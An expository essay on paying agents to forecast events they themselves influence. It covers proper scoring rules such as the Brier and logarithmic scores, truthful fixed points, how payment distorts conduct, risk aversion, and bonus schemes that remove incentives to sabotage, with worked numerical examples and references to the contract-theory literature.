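# Paying agents to predict their own actions

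## What changes when the forecaster controls the event?

A self-prediction is a forecast of an event that the forecaster's own later action influences. For example, a sales manager may tell head office how much her region will sell next quarter, or a student may state his chance of passing Friday's exam. Other people often want such forecasts and will pay for good ones, because head office has to order stock and the student's tutor has to decide how much help to offer. But paying for accuracy also gives the forecaster a reason to change the event. Work on this problem draws on decision theory, the statistics of forecasting, and contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how to pay people whose knowledge or effort the payer cannot see.

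Economists call the party who pays for the forecast the principal, and the party who forecasts and acts the agent. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives an example in which the agent does not predict his own actions. A mayor, the principal, must choose between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall. She asks the local weather forecaster, the agent, for the probability of rain, and will rent the hall if it is above some threshold. She needs to pay him in a way that makes him say what he really thinks.

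### Paying for a forecast of rain

A scoring rule is a payment S(r, y) that depends on the report r and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose the mayor pays 100 × (1 − (r − y)²), which is 100 minus a penalty proportional to the squared error. The table shows what several reports earn and what a forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 0.7 expects to earn from each.

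| Report | Payment if it rains | Payment if it stays dry | Expected payment at a belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 91 | 51 | 79 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 19 | 75 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 70 |

A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 earns 79 on average by reporting 0.7, and less with any other report. For a belief p and a report r, the expected payment is 100 × (1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²). The term p(1 − p) measures how uncertain the weather is, and the forecaster can't change it. He can only reduce (r − p)², which is zero when he reports r = p.

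A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief maximises the expected payment, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected payment. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. If the mayor paid 100 × r when it rained and 100 × (1 − r) when it stayed dry, where r is the reported probability of rain, the same forecaster, who believes the chance of rain is 0.7, would expect 58 from reporting 0.7 and 70 from reporting 1, so he would exaggerate.

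Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the squared-error rule, which forecasters still call the Brier score, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He was responding to a complaint that forecasters would hedge and game a scoring system, because it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the score than to work out the weather. He wanted a system that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". His version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 for perfect forecasting to 2 for the worst possible. In his table of ten actual forecasts, with rain on three occasions, the forecasts scored 0.19, while forecasting a 0.3 chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42.

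*ExpEcon Methods*, Healy's lecture slides on eliciting beliefs in experiments, treats a proper scoring rule as a menu of bets. Each report is a bet that makes one payment if the event happens and another if it does not. The agent picks the bet that looks best given her belief, so her choice reveals that belief. Plotting an honest agent's expected payment against the true probability p gives the expected-score curve G(p). For the mayor's rule, the curve is U-shaped, with a height of 100 at p = 0 and p = 1, and 75 at p = 0.5. Every proper rule has a convex curve, meaning one that never bends downwards, and each bet on the menu is a straight line touching the curve from below.

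All of this, including the calculations below, assumes that the agent cares only about the average payment. Someone who dislikes gambles would move her report towards 0.5, which pays 75 for certain. Experimenters often avoid this problem by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize, so that a score of 79 gives a 79% chance of winning, say, $8.

### Paying for a forecast of one's own conduct

Suppose the event is "I will go to the gym tomorrow" instead of rain, and the payments stay the same. An agent who reports 0 and stays home collects 100, as does an agent who reports 1 and goes. Reporting 0.5 brings 75 whatever she does. The agent can eliminate the p(1 − p) term, which the weather forecaster had to accept, by choosing what to do and forecasting that. If she would otherwise have had a 0.7 chance of going, becoming certain either to go or to stay home adds 21 to her expected payment.

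The classical theory rules this case out at the start. John McCarthy's "Measures of the value of information" (1956), one of the founding papers on proper scoring rules, contains the assumption that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote the passage and observe that most later work relies on the same assumption. A self-prediction drops the half of it that concerns the forecaster. (A forecast can also change the outcome because the principal or the public reacts to it, which is a related problem with different answers.)

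Controlling the event is also different from having a stake in what the principal does with the forecast. In a variant of the ceremony example, Boutilier lets the forecaster be a relative of the banquet hall's owner, who might get a small kickback if the mayor rents the hall. This gives him a motive to exaggerate the chance of rain. But he can't affect whether it rains, and the mayor can in principle restore honesty by adding a payment that offsets his interest in the hall. The gym-goer can make the event match her report, even if she has no interest in anyone's decision.

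An agent can have more or less control over an event. One way to represent the degree of control is with the action cost C(p), which is what the agent gives up, apart from the score, by making the event happen with probability p.

- With no control, one value of p is free and all the others are out of reach. This is the weather forecaster.
- With partial control, the agent can move p at a cost. The sales manager can work weekends to raise her chance of hitting a figure, or annoy some customers to lower it.
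- With complete control, every p from 0 to 1 is free. This is the gym-goer who does not care either way about exercise.

Most of the interesting cases involve partial control. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, study two traders who bet on an event that each can influence by costly action. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, consider experts who first report and can then act to shift the probabilities. Partial control also arises in experiments that weren't designed to study it. Healy lists a subject's own quiz performance among the standard things that experimenters elicit beliefs about, along with an opponent's move in a game. Unlike the opponent's move, the quiz result is partly under the subject's control, because she can always answer a question wrong on purpose.

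### The order of events, and what honesty means

In the usual account, which Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, set out, the principal publishes the rule, the forecaster reports, the world takes its course and the principal pays. A self-prediction adds a step:

1. The principal announces the payment rule.
2. The agent reports r.
3. The agent acts.
4. The outcome y occurs.
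5. The principal pays S(r, y).

The agent acts after reporting, so the report has already fixed how much each outcome will pay. Under the squared-error rule, an agent who has reported r earns 100 × (2r − 1) more if the event happens than if it does not. An agent who reports 0.7 therefore earns 40 more by going to the gym, one who reports 0.3 earns 40 more by staying home, and one who reports 0.5 earns the same either way.

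When the forecaster controls the event, it is less obvious what an honest report is. Suppose an agent wakes up fresh seven days in ten. A gym visit is worth 10 to her on a fresh day and −30 on a tired day, in the same units as the payments. Without any payment she goes only on fresh days, so the probability that she goes is 0.7. But if she reports 0.7 and then wakes up tired, she is paid 40 more for going than for staying home. That outweighs the −30, so she goes. She would also go if she woke up fresh, so once she has reported 0.7, the true probability is 1.

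A self-prediction is therefore truthful if it equals the probability of the event given everything the agent expects to do, including her response to the reward. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to any prediction that affects its own outcome, and calls a prediction a fixed point if it matches the expert's beliefs after she has made it. For the gym-goer, a prediction of 1 is a fixed point, because with 100 at stake she will go even on the worst mornings. A prediction of 0 is also a fixed point, because going would then cost her 100.

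Never going to the gym gives up the fresh-day visits, worth 7 on average, so C(0) = 7. Always going adds the tired-day visits, which leave her 9 worse off on average, so C(1) = 9. She nets 93 from reporting 0 and staying home, and 91 from reporting 1 and going. She therefore truthfully reports 0 and stops going, though she used to go seven days in ten. If a visit on a fresh day were worth 20 to her instead of 10, never going would give up 14, and she would report 1 and go every time. A proper rule can keep a self-prediction truthful under fairly broad conditions, as it does in both versions here, but a modest change in how much she likes the gym switches her from never going to always going.

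### Two things a principal may want

Whether this outcome is good for the principal depends on why they wanted the forecast. A gym owner who wants to know how many staff to schedule gets a perfect forecast either way. In the first version, a doctor who wants her patient to exercise ends up paying the patient 100 for not exercising. A researcher who wanted to know how often people exercise when nobody pays them learns very little, since the true figure was 0.7 and the paid report was 0 or 1.

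The principal wants an honest report, but also has a separate aim for the agent's conduct, which the principal may want to leave undistorted or to improve. These aims are easy to confuse in weather forecasting, where payment can distort only the report. Brier's requirement that scoring have no undesirable influence on the forecaster is much harder to meet when scoring can also affect what the forecaster does. Even in weather forecasting, a strictly proper rule on its own guarantees only honest reports.

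### Learning about an event and changing it

An agent can put effort into learning about an event or into changing it, and a principal will usually want to treat the two differently. The theory of scoring rules has long dealt with the first kind of effort. Suppose the weather forecaster starts with a probability of 0.5 and so expects a payment of 75. An afternoon studying the charts will move his probability to either 0.9 or 0.1, and either way he will then expect 91. The afternoon is worth 16 to him, so he will do the work if he values his time at less than that.

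The gym-goer can gain the same 16 without learning anything. If she starts with a 50% chance of going and arranges her day so that she is 90% sure to stay home, her expected payment also rises from 75 to 91. The squared-error rule pays an agent as much for certainty it creates as for certainty it gains by learning.

This matters for attempts to strengthen the incentive to learn. Li and colleagues look for the proper rule that rewards effort most when payments must stay within fixed limits. For a single quantity, the best rule has a V-shaped expected-score curve with its lowest point at the agent's belief before doing any work. With a starting belief of 0.5 and payments between 0 and 100, the rule pays 100 for correctly calling rain or dry and nothing otherwise. The forecaster expects 50 before studying the charts and 90 after, so the afternoon's work is now worth 40 instead of 16. One of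 their applications is peer grading, where a student forecasts the marks that teaching staff would give to a classmate's work. Reading the work carefully improves the forecast but doesn't change the staff's marks, so a strong incentive does no harm. Under the same rule, though, the gym-goer's gain from making up her mind doubles from 25 to 50, because when the forecaster controls the event, a stronger reward for learning also strengthens the reward for interfering.

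The same activity often involves both kinds of effort. A student who takes a practice paper before predicting his exam mark learns how good he is and also gets better.

McCarthy came to see the two problems as connected. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that in his 1956 paper he had let the weatherman run experiments at his own expense, and had asked how to make him run the ones the principal would choose if she were paying. The solution was to sell the weatherman the business whose profits depend on the weather and make a fair side bet with him at the odds that held before any experiment. A colleague had found an error affecting the case of just two kinds of weather, which McCarthy never followed up. McCarthy then turned to a contractor whose actions fully determine how a business does. He conjectured that only selling the contractor the business would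 make him work as hard as an owner. If the contractor could not afford it, McCarthy expected the available contracts to motivate him only partly, and he had no theorem showing how much.

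## When does a proper scoring rule keep a self-prediction truthful?

The gym-goer reported truthfully in both versions of the example, although the payment changed how often she went. More generally, a strictly proper rule keeps self-predictions truthful whenever the agent wants the same things when she acts as when she reports, takes every reward into account, and cares only about average payments. How much the rule changes her behavior depends on how quickly the reward for changing it grows compared with what she gives up by doing so.

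### Honest reports and changed actions

The expected-score curve G determines what a proper rule pays. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, give the payments for a yes-or-no event as

- G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) if the event happens,
- G(r) − rG′(r) if it does not,

where r is the report and G′(r) is the slope of the curve at r. The two payments differ by G′(r), so the slope is the amount the agent has riding on the event once she has reported. If she reports r and the event then has probability p, she expects

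G(r) + (p − r)G′(r).

This is the height at p of the line that touches the curve at r. Under a strictly proper rule, the line lies below the curve everywhere else, so for any p the best report is p itself, which pays G(p).

If the agent also chooses p, at an action cost of C(p), she does best to report whichever p she chooses, so she picks the p that maximises G(p) − C(p).

*Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (Papireddygari and Waggoner, 2022) obtains this result for an agent with a finite list of actions. In the paper's example, a television company hires a producer who can make script A or script B, and A costs her more. If market research finds that subscribers prefer shows with a female lead, A has an 80% chance of being a hit and B has a 50% chance. If it finds that they don't, the chances are 40% for A and 30% for B. The company would like A in the first case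 and B in the second.

Suppose the company pays the producer for predicting a hit, using the mayor's rule of 100 minus a squared-error penalty. When subscribers prefer a woman in the lead, an honest producer expects 84 from script A and 75 from script B, so she makes A if it costs her less than 9 more than B. When they don't, she expects 76 from A and 79 from B, so she makes B. The company gets the plan it wanted, but partly by luck. In the second case, B pays more because its 30% chance of a hit is easier to predict than A's 40% chance, and she would still choose B if the two scripts cost the same.

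For an agent who can choose any probability, the rest follows by calculus. If the best p lies strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies

G′(p) = C′(p).

The left side is how much more she is paid if the event happens than if it doesn't, and the right side is the marginal cost of making the event more likely. Without a payment, she would choose the probability p₀ at which C′(p₀) = 0. With the payment, she moves away from p₀ unless G′(p₀) is also zero.

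If payments are measured as a fraction of the maximum, so that the mayor's 100 becomes 1, the Brier score has G(p) = 1 − p + p² and G′(p) = 2p − 1. Suppose the action cost is C(p) = (k/2)(p − 0.6)². The agent would then choose 0.6 if nobody paid her, and a larger k makes her behavior harder to change. Setting G′(p) = C′(p) gives p = (0.6k − 1)/(k − 2).

| k | Probability she chooses and reports | Expected payment | Action cost | Net |
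|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.625 | 0.766 | 0.003 | 0.763 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| 2.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.176 | 0.824 |

Staying at 0.6 and reporting it would net her 0.76 in every row. At k = 2.2 the formula gives 1.6, which is impossible, so she stops at 1, because every increase up to that point earns her more than it costs. All three reports are truthful, but only the first is close to what she would have done unpaid.

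### Reporting first and acting later

The agent can still change her plan after she reports r. She then chooses the p, written f(r), at which C′(p) = G′(r). In the Brier example, f(r) = 0.6 + (2r − 1)/k, restricted to the range from 0 to 1.

When k = 3 and she reports 0.6, she earns 0.2 more if the event happens than if it does not. She therefore raises its probability to 0.667, which makes her report too low. If she had reported 0.667, she would have raised the probability to 0.711. Each correction closes a third of the remaining gap to 0.8, and if she reports 0.8, she also chooses 0.8.

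It may seem that she could profit from this response, for instance by reporting a high figure in order to give herself a reason to work harder. To see whether she can, write down what she nets from a report r when she foresees her own reaction to it:

V(r) = G(r) + (f(r) − r)G′(r) − C(f(r)).

The effect of a slightly higher report is

V′(r) = (f(r) − r)G″(r) + f′(r)[G′(r) − C′(f(r))],

where G″ is the curvature of G, the rate at which its slope changes. The first term is the effect on her score if her behaviour stays the same. The second is the effect through her behaviour, and it is zero, because she chose f(r) precisely so that C′(f(r)) = G′(r).

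This is an instance of the envelope theorem. When someone has chosen the best action, a small change in that action makes almost no difference to her payoff, just as a small step at the top of a smooth hill hardly changes your height. So we can ignore how she adjusts her action when we calculate how a small change in circumstances affects her payoff. (If she is at a probability of 0 or 1 and stays there, f′(r) is zero, so the second term is zero anyway.) The remaining term is (f(r) − r)G″(r), and since G″ is positive, it is zero only if f(r) = r. The best report between 0 and 1 therefore equals the probability she then chooses.

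A shorter argument also covers finite lists of actions and curves with corners. Suppose her best plan were to report r and then act so that the event has a different probability p. She could instead report p and act the same way, at the same action cost, for a higher expected payment. So her best plan never includes a false report.

Both arguments assume that the reporter and the later actor are one agent with the same aims. If the report changes the event because other people respond to it, their response doesn't maximise her payoff, and the second term in V′(r) is generally not zero. She may then gain by misreporting to influence them. Oesterheld and colleagues find that when a prediction affects its own outcome in this way, the report with the highest expected score is generally not honest. An agent who expects her later self to have different aims faces a similar problem.

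### When the agent goes to an extreme

The condition f(r) = r identifies truthful reports, but a truthful report can be bad for the agent. When k = 1, the slopes of G and C are equal at p = 0.4, and if she reports 0.4 she will choose 0.4. This nets her 0.74, the least of any truthful plan. She would net 0.82 by reporting 0 and making sure the event doesn't happen, and 0.92 by reporting 1 and making sure it does.

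For the agent to stop at a probability between 0 and 1, the cost curve must bend upwards at least as sharply as the score curve at that point. If C″ is greater than G″, the cost of raising p further grows faster than the reward for doing so. If C″ is smaller, a slightly higher report leads her to raise p by more than the increase in the report, so she gains by going further still. When G″ exceeds C″ throughout, she always ends at 0 or 1. The Brier score has a curvature of 2 everywhere, so the dividing line in the example is k = 2. At k = 2.2 the cost is more curved than the score, but she still ends at an extreme. The cost of raising p further must also catch up with the reward before p reaches 1, which in this example requires k to be more than 2.5.

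Papireddygari and Waggoner show the same condition graphically. If the agent prefers a certain action, one can slide G up or down until it touches the cost curve at that action and lies below the curve everywhere else. G is convex, so it also lies above its tangent line there, and therefore between that line and the cost curve. The graph also shows which actions no payment rule can bring about. Suppose an agent has three actions that give an event probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, at costs of 0, 6 and 8. She can toss a coin between the outer two and get a probability of 0.5 for an average cost of 4, so she'll never choose the middle action, which costs 6.

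The choice of scoring rule also affects how much the agent changes her behavior. The logarithmic score pays the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Its curvature is 1/(p(1 − p)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1. Suppose the agent has a cost with k = 4, and we halve the logarithmic score so that its curvature at 0.5 equals that of the Brier score. The Brier score moves her from 0.6 to 0.7, while the halved logarithmic score moves her to 1. She reports truthfully under both, but a principal who wants to leave her behavior roughly unchanged has good reason to avoid rules that become steep near certainty.

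### Keeping the stakes small

A principal can limit the change in conduct by paying less. Multiply the Brier score by a factor e. The condition becomes e(2p − 1) = k(p − p₀), and the agent moves by

p − p₀ = e(2p₀ − 1)/(k − 2e),

as long as k is more than 2e and the result stays between 0 and 1. With p₀ = 0.6 and k = 3, the full score moves her by 0.2. A tenth of the score, e = 0.1, moves her by about 0.007.

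The formula also implies that the Brier score exaggerates whatever tendency the agent already had. An agent who would have chosen a probability above 0.5 chooses a higher one, an agent who would have chosen one below 0.5 chooses a lower one, and an agent who would have chosen exactly 0.5 still does.

In some cases small payments don't change conduct at all. The gym-goer stood to lose 10 by skipping the gym on a fresh day and 30 by going on a tired one, and with a maximum payment of 100 she switched to never going. If the maximum is 25 and she reports 0.7, she earns 10 more by going than by staying home, which isn't enough to get her out on a tired day. She goes seven days in ten, as she did before she was paid, and expects to net 19.75. Reporting 0 and never going would net her 18, and reporting 1 and always going would net 16. Her conduct stays the same for any maximum payment below about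 33, because without payment she prefers one choice by at least 10 every day. The agent with the smooth cost curve is sometimes nearly indifferent, so even a tiny payment has some effect on her.

However, small payments give the agent little reason to report carefully. Under the scaled Brier score, a report that is wrong by an amount d costs her e × d² on average. An error of 0.1 costs her 0.01 of the original maximum payment at full scale, but only 0.001 of it at e = 0.1, which may be too little to make thinking about the answer worthwhile. Small stakes suit cases where the agent already knows her plans well and has no particular reason to hide them.

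### Why no strictly proper rule leaves conduct alone

If the agent can move p freely over some interval, no strictly proper rule rewards honesty while leaving the agent's conduct unchanged.

Suppose she can choose any probability p between a and b at no cost. The payment leaves her choice unaffected only if her expected payment, G(p), is the same for every p in that interval. But a strictly proper rule has a strictly convex G, which is not constant over any interval. For any m strictly between a and b, G(m) is lower than the larger of G(a) and G(b), so she always prefers one of the endpoints to anything in the middle. Adding a bonus or a fine for the event does not help, because it only adds a linear term to G, which remains strictly convex.

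Free movement of this kind isn't far-fetched. Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, study a software worker who can't finish a task sooner than his best effort allows but can finish later at no cost to himself. If the company penalises the squared error of his predicted finishing time, he can name a late date, wait and deliver on the day. (Bacon and colleagues look for rules that reward honesty and also make slowness costly, which is a different aim from neutrality.)

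A similar difficulty arises when moving p is costly but the principal doesn't know p₀. If the agent's cost curve is smooth, a rule leaves p at p₀ only if G′(p₀) = 0. The principal can arrange this for one value of p₀ by choosing a G with its minimum there. To arrange it for every possible p₀, the principal would need a flat G, and the rule would then pay the same whatever the agent reported.

A principal could settle for a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. If G is flat between 0.4 and 0.7, an agent who can change her probability within that range has no reason to do so. But she also has no reason to report 0.5 rather than 0.6, so the principal learns only that the probability is somewhere in the range.

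### Rewards for the event and rewards for the report

Most people who predict their own conduct have interests besides the payment for accuracy. A salesperson earns commission on the sale she predicts, and a high forecast may please her boss. These two interests have different effects.

The agent with k = 10 chooses and reports 0.625 under the Brier score alone. If she also receives 0.2 when the event happens, she raises the probability to 0.65 and reports 0.65. The extra payment depends only on the outcome, so it acts like a lower action cost. An agent who cares only about averages still reports truthfully when she has an outside stake in the event, although the stake changes how she acts.

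If a boss's goodwill, worth 0.2 × r to her, replaces the commission, the extra reward depends only on her report. For any p, her best report is p + 0.1, since exaggerating further would lower her expected score by as much as it raised the goodwill. The higher report also means she gains more if the event happens, so she works harder. She acts as she did with the commission, but her report is now false, because she reports 0.75 when the true probability is 0.65.

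In general, the exaggeration equals the value of a slightly higher report divided by G″. A principal who knows this value can offset it, as the mayor could offset the forecaster's kickback. Boutilier shows that if she knows it only roughly, she can still bound the misreporting, and that the bound is tighter where the net score curve is more strongly convex. Since she acts differently only when the forecast crosses a threshold, she can concentrate the curvature around that threshold. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, consider experts who care about a decision that depends on their forecasts, such as how much a city spends on flood barriers. They prove that if the decision responds to the forecasts at all, no finite budget rules out manipulation. In the worst case, manipulation changes the decision by an amount at least proportional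 to the size of the experts' interests divided by the budget.

Both papers deal with experts who can't influence the event, and their remedy is a larger or better-placed reward for accuracy. With a self-prediction, the curvature that protects the report also pushes conduct towards the extremes. Bounded payments also limit the curvature. As Healy points out, if payments must stay between 0 and 1, the slope of G must stay between −1 and 1, so the average curvature can't exceed 2. The Brier score has a curvature of 2 throughout, and every other rule with payments in this range has a lower curvature somewhere.

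An agent may also misreport if its forecast affects later rewards. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) describes an expert who receives a clue on Sunday and another on Tuesday, while the public receives one on Monday. Any two different clues together reveal the answer. A proper scoring rule pays the expert for improving on the public's current forecast each time he speaks. Under most such rules, he does better by hiding what he knows on Sunday, because an honest forecast might let the public work out the answer on Monday and leave him nothing to add on Tuesday. Similarly, if an employee's forecast this month affects what her employer expects next month, she has more at stake than this month's score.

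### Risk aversion

So far the agent has cared only about average payments. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who thinks a project has a 0.75 chance of success. Under the mayor's rule, an honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, so an analyst who dislikes risk enough will instead report 0.5, which pays 75 either way.

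Armantier and Treich work out the size and direction of such distortions for every proper rule and every risk-averse agent, assuming the agent cannot affect the event. Under the usual rules, which pay a report of 0.5 the same whether or not the event happens, she moves her report towards 0.5, and a more risk-averse agent moves it further. She still reports truthfully if her belief is 0, 0.5 or 1.

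If the agent is risk-averse, an outside stake in the event distorts her report, although it didn't when she cared only about her average payoff. Suppose she will receive a bonus if the event happens. Extra money is then worth more to her if the event doesn't happen, because she won't have the bonus. Reporting a lower probability earns her more from the scoring rule in that case, so she uses the rule as insurance. A cautious salesperson on commission has the same reason to understate her chance of a sale.

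If the agent can also bet on the event, her report may become uninformative. With a bet at even odds, she reports 0.5 across a range of beliefs. As she becomes more confident within this range, she raises her bet but doesn't change her report.

Armantier and Treich tested these predictions in Ouagadougou in 2009 with 301 current and former university students, who chose payments that depended on throws of two ten-sided dice. In the basic version, a student could earn at most 4,000 CFA francs, or about $9. Reports leaned towards the middle, as the theory predicts. They leaned further when the payments were ten times larger, and were less biased but noisier when the payments were hypothetical. A bonus paid if the event happened lowered the reports, and students who bet more on an event gave more biased reports about it. Nobody can influence the dice, so the experiment isolates the effect on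 reports and does not test how cautious people behave when they control the event.

A cautious agent who controls the outcome can avoid risk by making it certain, as well as by adjusting her report. Suppose she has the exponential utility that Liu and Saona assume, so her attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on her wealth, and she values a coin toss between 0 and 1 at 0.28. If she believed that an event beyond her control had a 0.75 chance, she would report about 0.64. Under the earlier cost curve with p₀ = 0.6 and k = 10, her conduct is hard to change, so she avoids risk mainly through the report, choosing a probability of about 0.61 and reporting about 0.56. At k = 3 she makes the event certain and reports 1, whereas an agent who cared only about her average payoff would choose a probability of 0.8. So risk aversion can make a self-prediction less honest when conduct is hard to change, and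 can distort the conduct itself when it is easier to change.

In one remedy that Liu and Saona review, the principal starts from a proper score and pays, for each score, the sum of money that gives the agent that much utility. This requires knowing the agent's utility function, which she usually won't. They show that any rule that is proper at every level of risk aversion in their model either ignores the report or, apart from some freedom at reports of 0 and 1, pays one fixed amount if the outcome the agent called more likely occurs and a lower fixed amount if it doesn't. The second kind of rule reveals only which outcome the agent thinks more likely. It also gives the agent a strong incentive to make that outcome happen. With payments of 1 and 0, a risk-neutral agent raises the outcome's probability from 0.6 to 0.7 when k = 10, and to 0.93 when k = 3.

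The principal can still learn the exact probability by paying in chances of winning a prize, as experimenters often do. Healy notes that people in experiments generally haven't treated such chances as the theory requires, though the results for scoring rules are better. If the agent does treat them that way, and her action cost is separate from her enjoyment of the prize, she again maximises G(p) − C(p). The value of the prize then takes the place of e, so the principal can still limit the change in her conduct by offering a small prize.

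## Which rules reward honesty without rewarding worse work?

Guaranteeing a failure is often easier than guaranteeing a success, so rewarding predictability can reward sabotage. Suppose a company pays an engineer the Brier score for forecasting whether her product will launch on time. If she does her best, the chance of an on-time launch is 0.7, and reporting 0.7 gives her an expected payment of 0.79. But she could report 0, make sure the launch is late, and collect 1.

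Shi and colleagues call a payment scheme principal-aligned if it gives agents no incentive to take actions that harm the principal. Their examples of harmful incentives include one to sabotage a product launch and a market on terrorist attacks that encourages someone to carry one out. Boutilier summarises their model as one in which the experts care only about the payment, while the principal attaches a value to each outcome.

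### A bonus for success

An agent who reports r earns G′(r) more if the event happens than if it doesn't. If the principal wants the event to happen, a rule is aligned when this difference is never negative, so G never falls as p rises. Under an aligned rule, the agent never chooses a probability below p₀, the one she would choose unpaid, because any lower probability would have a higher action cost and earn her no more than G(p₀).

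The Brier score is not aligned, because G falls as p rises from 0 to 0.5. The simplest fix is to add a fixed bonus b whenever the event happens. Like the salesperson's commission, the bonus gives the agent no reason to misreport, and the agent earns 2r − 1 + b more from success than from failure.

| Report | Gain from success, no bonus | Bonus of 0.5 | Bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
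| 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

For the rule to be aligned at every report, the bonus b must be at least 1, which is what the Brier score pays for a perfect forecast. A smaller bonus is enough if the company knows the engineer's prospects are good. If her best chance of success is 0.7, she expects 0.79 + 0.7b from trying and 1 from guaranteeing failure, so a bonus of 0.3 is enough to stop her from preferring sabotage. If her best chance were 0.1, she would need a bonus of 0.9. In general, the bonus must be at least 1 minus her best chance, so a company that has no idea what that chance is must offer a bonus of 1.

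The bonus can also improve her work. With a bonus of 1, the earlier agent with k = 10 raises her probability of success from 0.625 to 0.75.

If the company subtracts a flat payment of 1 from this rule, it pays 2r − r² for success and −r² for failure, and the expected-score curve is p². *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (Cai, Mahdian and colleagues, 2013) derives rules of this kind for a different problem, in which a website's operator must choose which merchant's discount coupon to show. Each merchant knows the chance p that a customer will buy, and the operator wants to maximise the merchant's value plus the customer's benefit, g(p). The winning merchant pays the second-highest total of value and benefit, minus a proper score whose expected-score curve is g. If g(p) = p², one of the paper's examples, the score is the aligned Brier score minus the flat payment.

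Cai and colleagues assume that a merchant can't change how attractive the deal is. But if customers benefit more from better deals, g rises with p, so the score would also give a merchant no reason to spoil the deal after winning. Their method needs g to be convex, and they prove that no truthful auction can maximise the total when g isn't convex.

### Why no bonus repairs the logarithmic score

Boutilier gives a general form of the logarithmic score in which the principal may add a different constant for each outcome, so a success bonus leaves the rule strictly proper. After a report of r, the agent receives ln r + b for success and ln(1 − r) for failure, so her gain from success is

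ln(r/(1 − r)) + b.

The first term is about −4.6 at a report of 0.01, −6.9 at 0.001 and −13.8 at one in a million. It falls without limit as r approaches zero, so with any finite bonus, the agent still wants the event not to happen when the report is low enough. For instance, with a bonus of 5, the rule is aligned only for reports above about 0.0067.

This may not matter much in practice. With a bonus of 5, an engineer whose best chance of success is one in a thousand does better by guaranteeing failure, but only by about 0.003, and the company loses only that chance. If even that is too much, the company can treat every report below 0.05 as 0.05. A bonus of 2.95 then makes the rule aligned everywhere. The company can't then distinguish a chance of 0.01 from one of 0.04, though it may not need to.

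### When there are more than two outcomes

Suppose a launch is worth nothing to the company if it is late, 8 if it is on time and 10 if it is early. The engineer now reports a probability for each outcome. Under the Brier score for several outcomes, her payment is twice the probability she gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all her probabilities.

The company might require only that she never gain by making the outcome worse, such as by holding back a product that was ready early. The payment must then never fall as the outcome improves, whatever she has reported. Brier score payments for any two outcomes differ by at most 2, so adding bonuses of 0 for late, 2 for on time and 4 for early is enough. The rule is still strictly proper, so the company learns all three probabilities.

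But some actions can either improve or worsen the outcome. Suppose she can launch on time for certain, or skip some tests and have a 70% chance of launching early and a 30% chance of launching late. The safe plan is worth 8 to the company, and skipping the tests is worth 7 on average. If she forecasts honestly, the safe plan pays her 3 (1 for the forecast and a bonus of 2), and the risky plan pays her 3.38 on average (0.58 for the forecast and a bonus of 2.8), so she skips the tests.

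The company could instead ask that she never gain from any action that lowers its expected value. This is a much stricter requirement. Fix her report, and compare a certain launch on time with a gamble that gives an 80% chance of launching early and a 20% chance of launching late. Both are worth 8 to the company. If one paid her more on average than the other, she would still prefer it after a change that made it slightly worse for the company. The two must therefore pay the same:

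payment for on time = 0.8 × payment for early + 0.2 × payment for late.

So the payment for an on-time launch must lie 80% of the way from the payment for late to the payment for early, just as its value does. The same argument applies to every outcome between the best and the worst. After any report r, the payment must therefore have the form

α(r) + β(r)u,

where u is the value of the outcome to the principal and β(r) is not negative. She receives a fixed amount plus a share of the value.

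This limits what the principal can learn. If the agent expects the outcome to be worth m on average, a report of r pays her α(r) + β(r)m on average, which depends on her beliefs only through m. An engineer who is certain of launching on time and one who expects the 80/20 gamble would expect the same pay for any given report. The company can reward honesty about the expected value, but it can't give either engineer a strict incentive to reveal the probabilities behind it.

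In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove a matching result for an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its outcome but leaves the principal to carry it out. Apart from some degenerate cases, a rule that rewards the best recommendation must pay a fixed amount plus a non-negative share of the principal's utility. Such a rule can strictly reward honesty only about the expected utility. They show that the ordinary Brier score can favor a worse action. If the best action makes ten outcomes equally likely, an honest forecast scores 0.1, while a bad action with a certain outcome scores 1, so the expert recommends the bad action.

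They interpret the rules that work as selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose each share pays u, and z shares cost z²/2 in total, so each further share costs more than the last. An expert who thinks a share is worth m buys until the next one would cost m, which happens at z = m, so the number she buys reveals m. She then earns zu − z²/2. For a yes-or-no event, u is 1 or 0 and z is her forecast probability r, so she earns half of the aligned Brier score, which is 2r − r² if the event happens and −r² if it doesn't. McCarthy proposed selling the contractor the whole business, whereas here the expert chooses how large a stake to buy.

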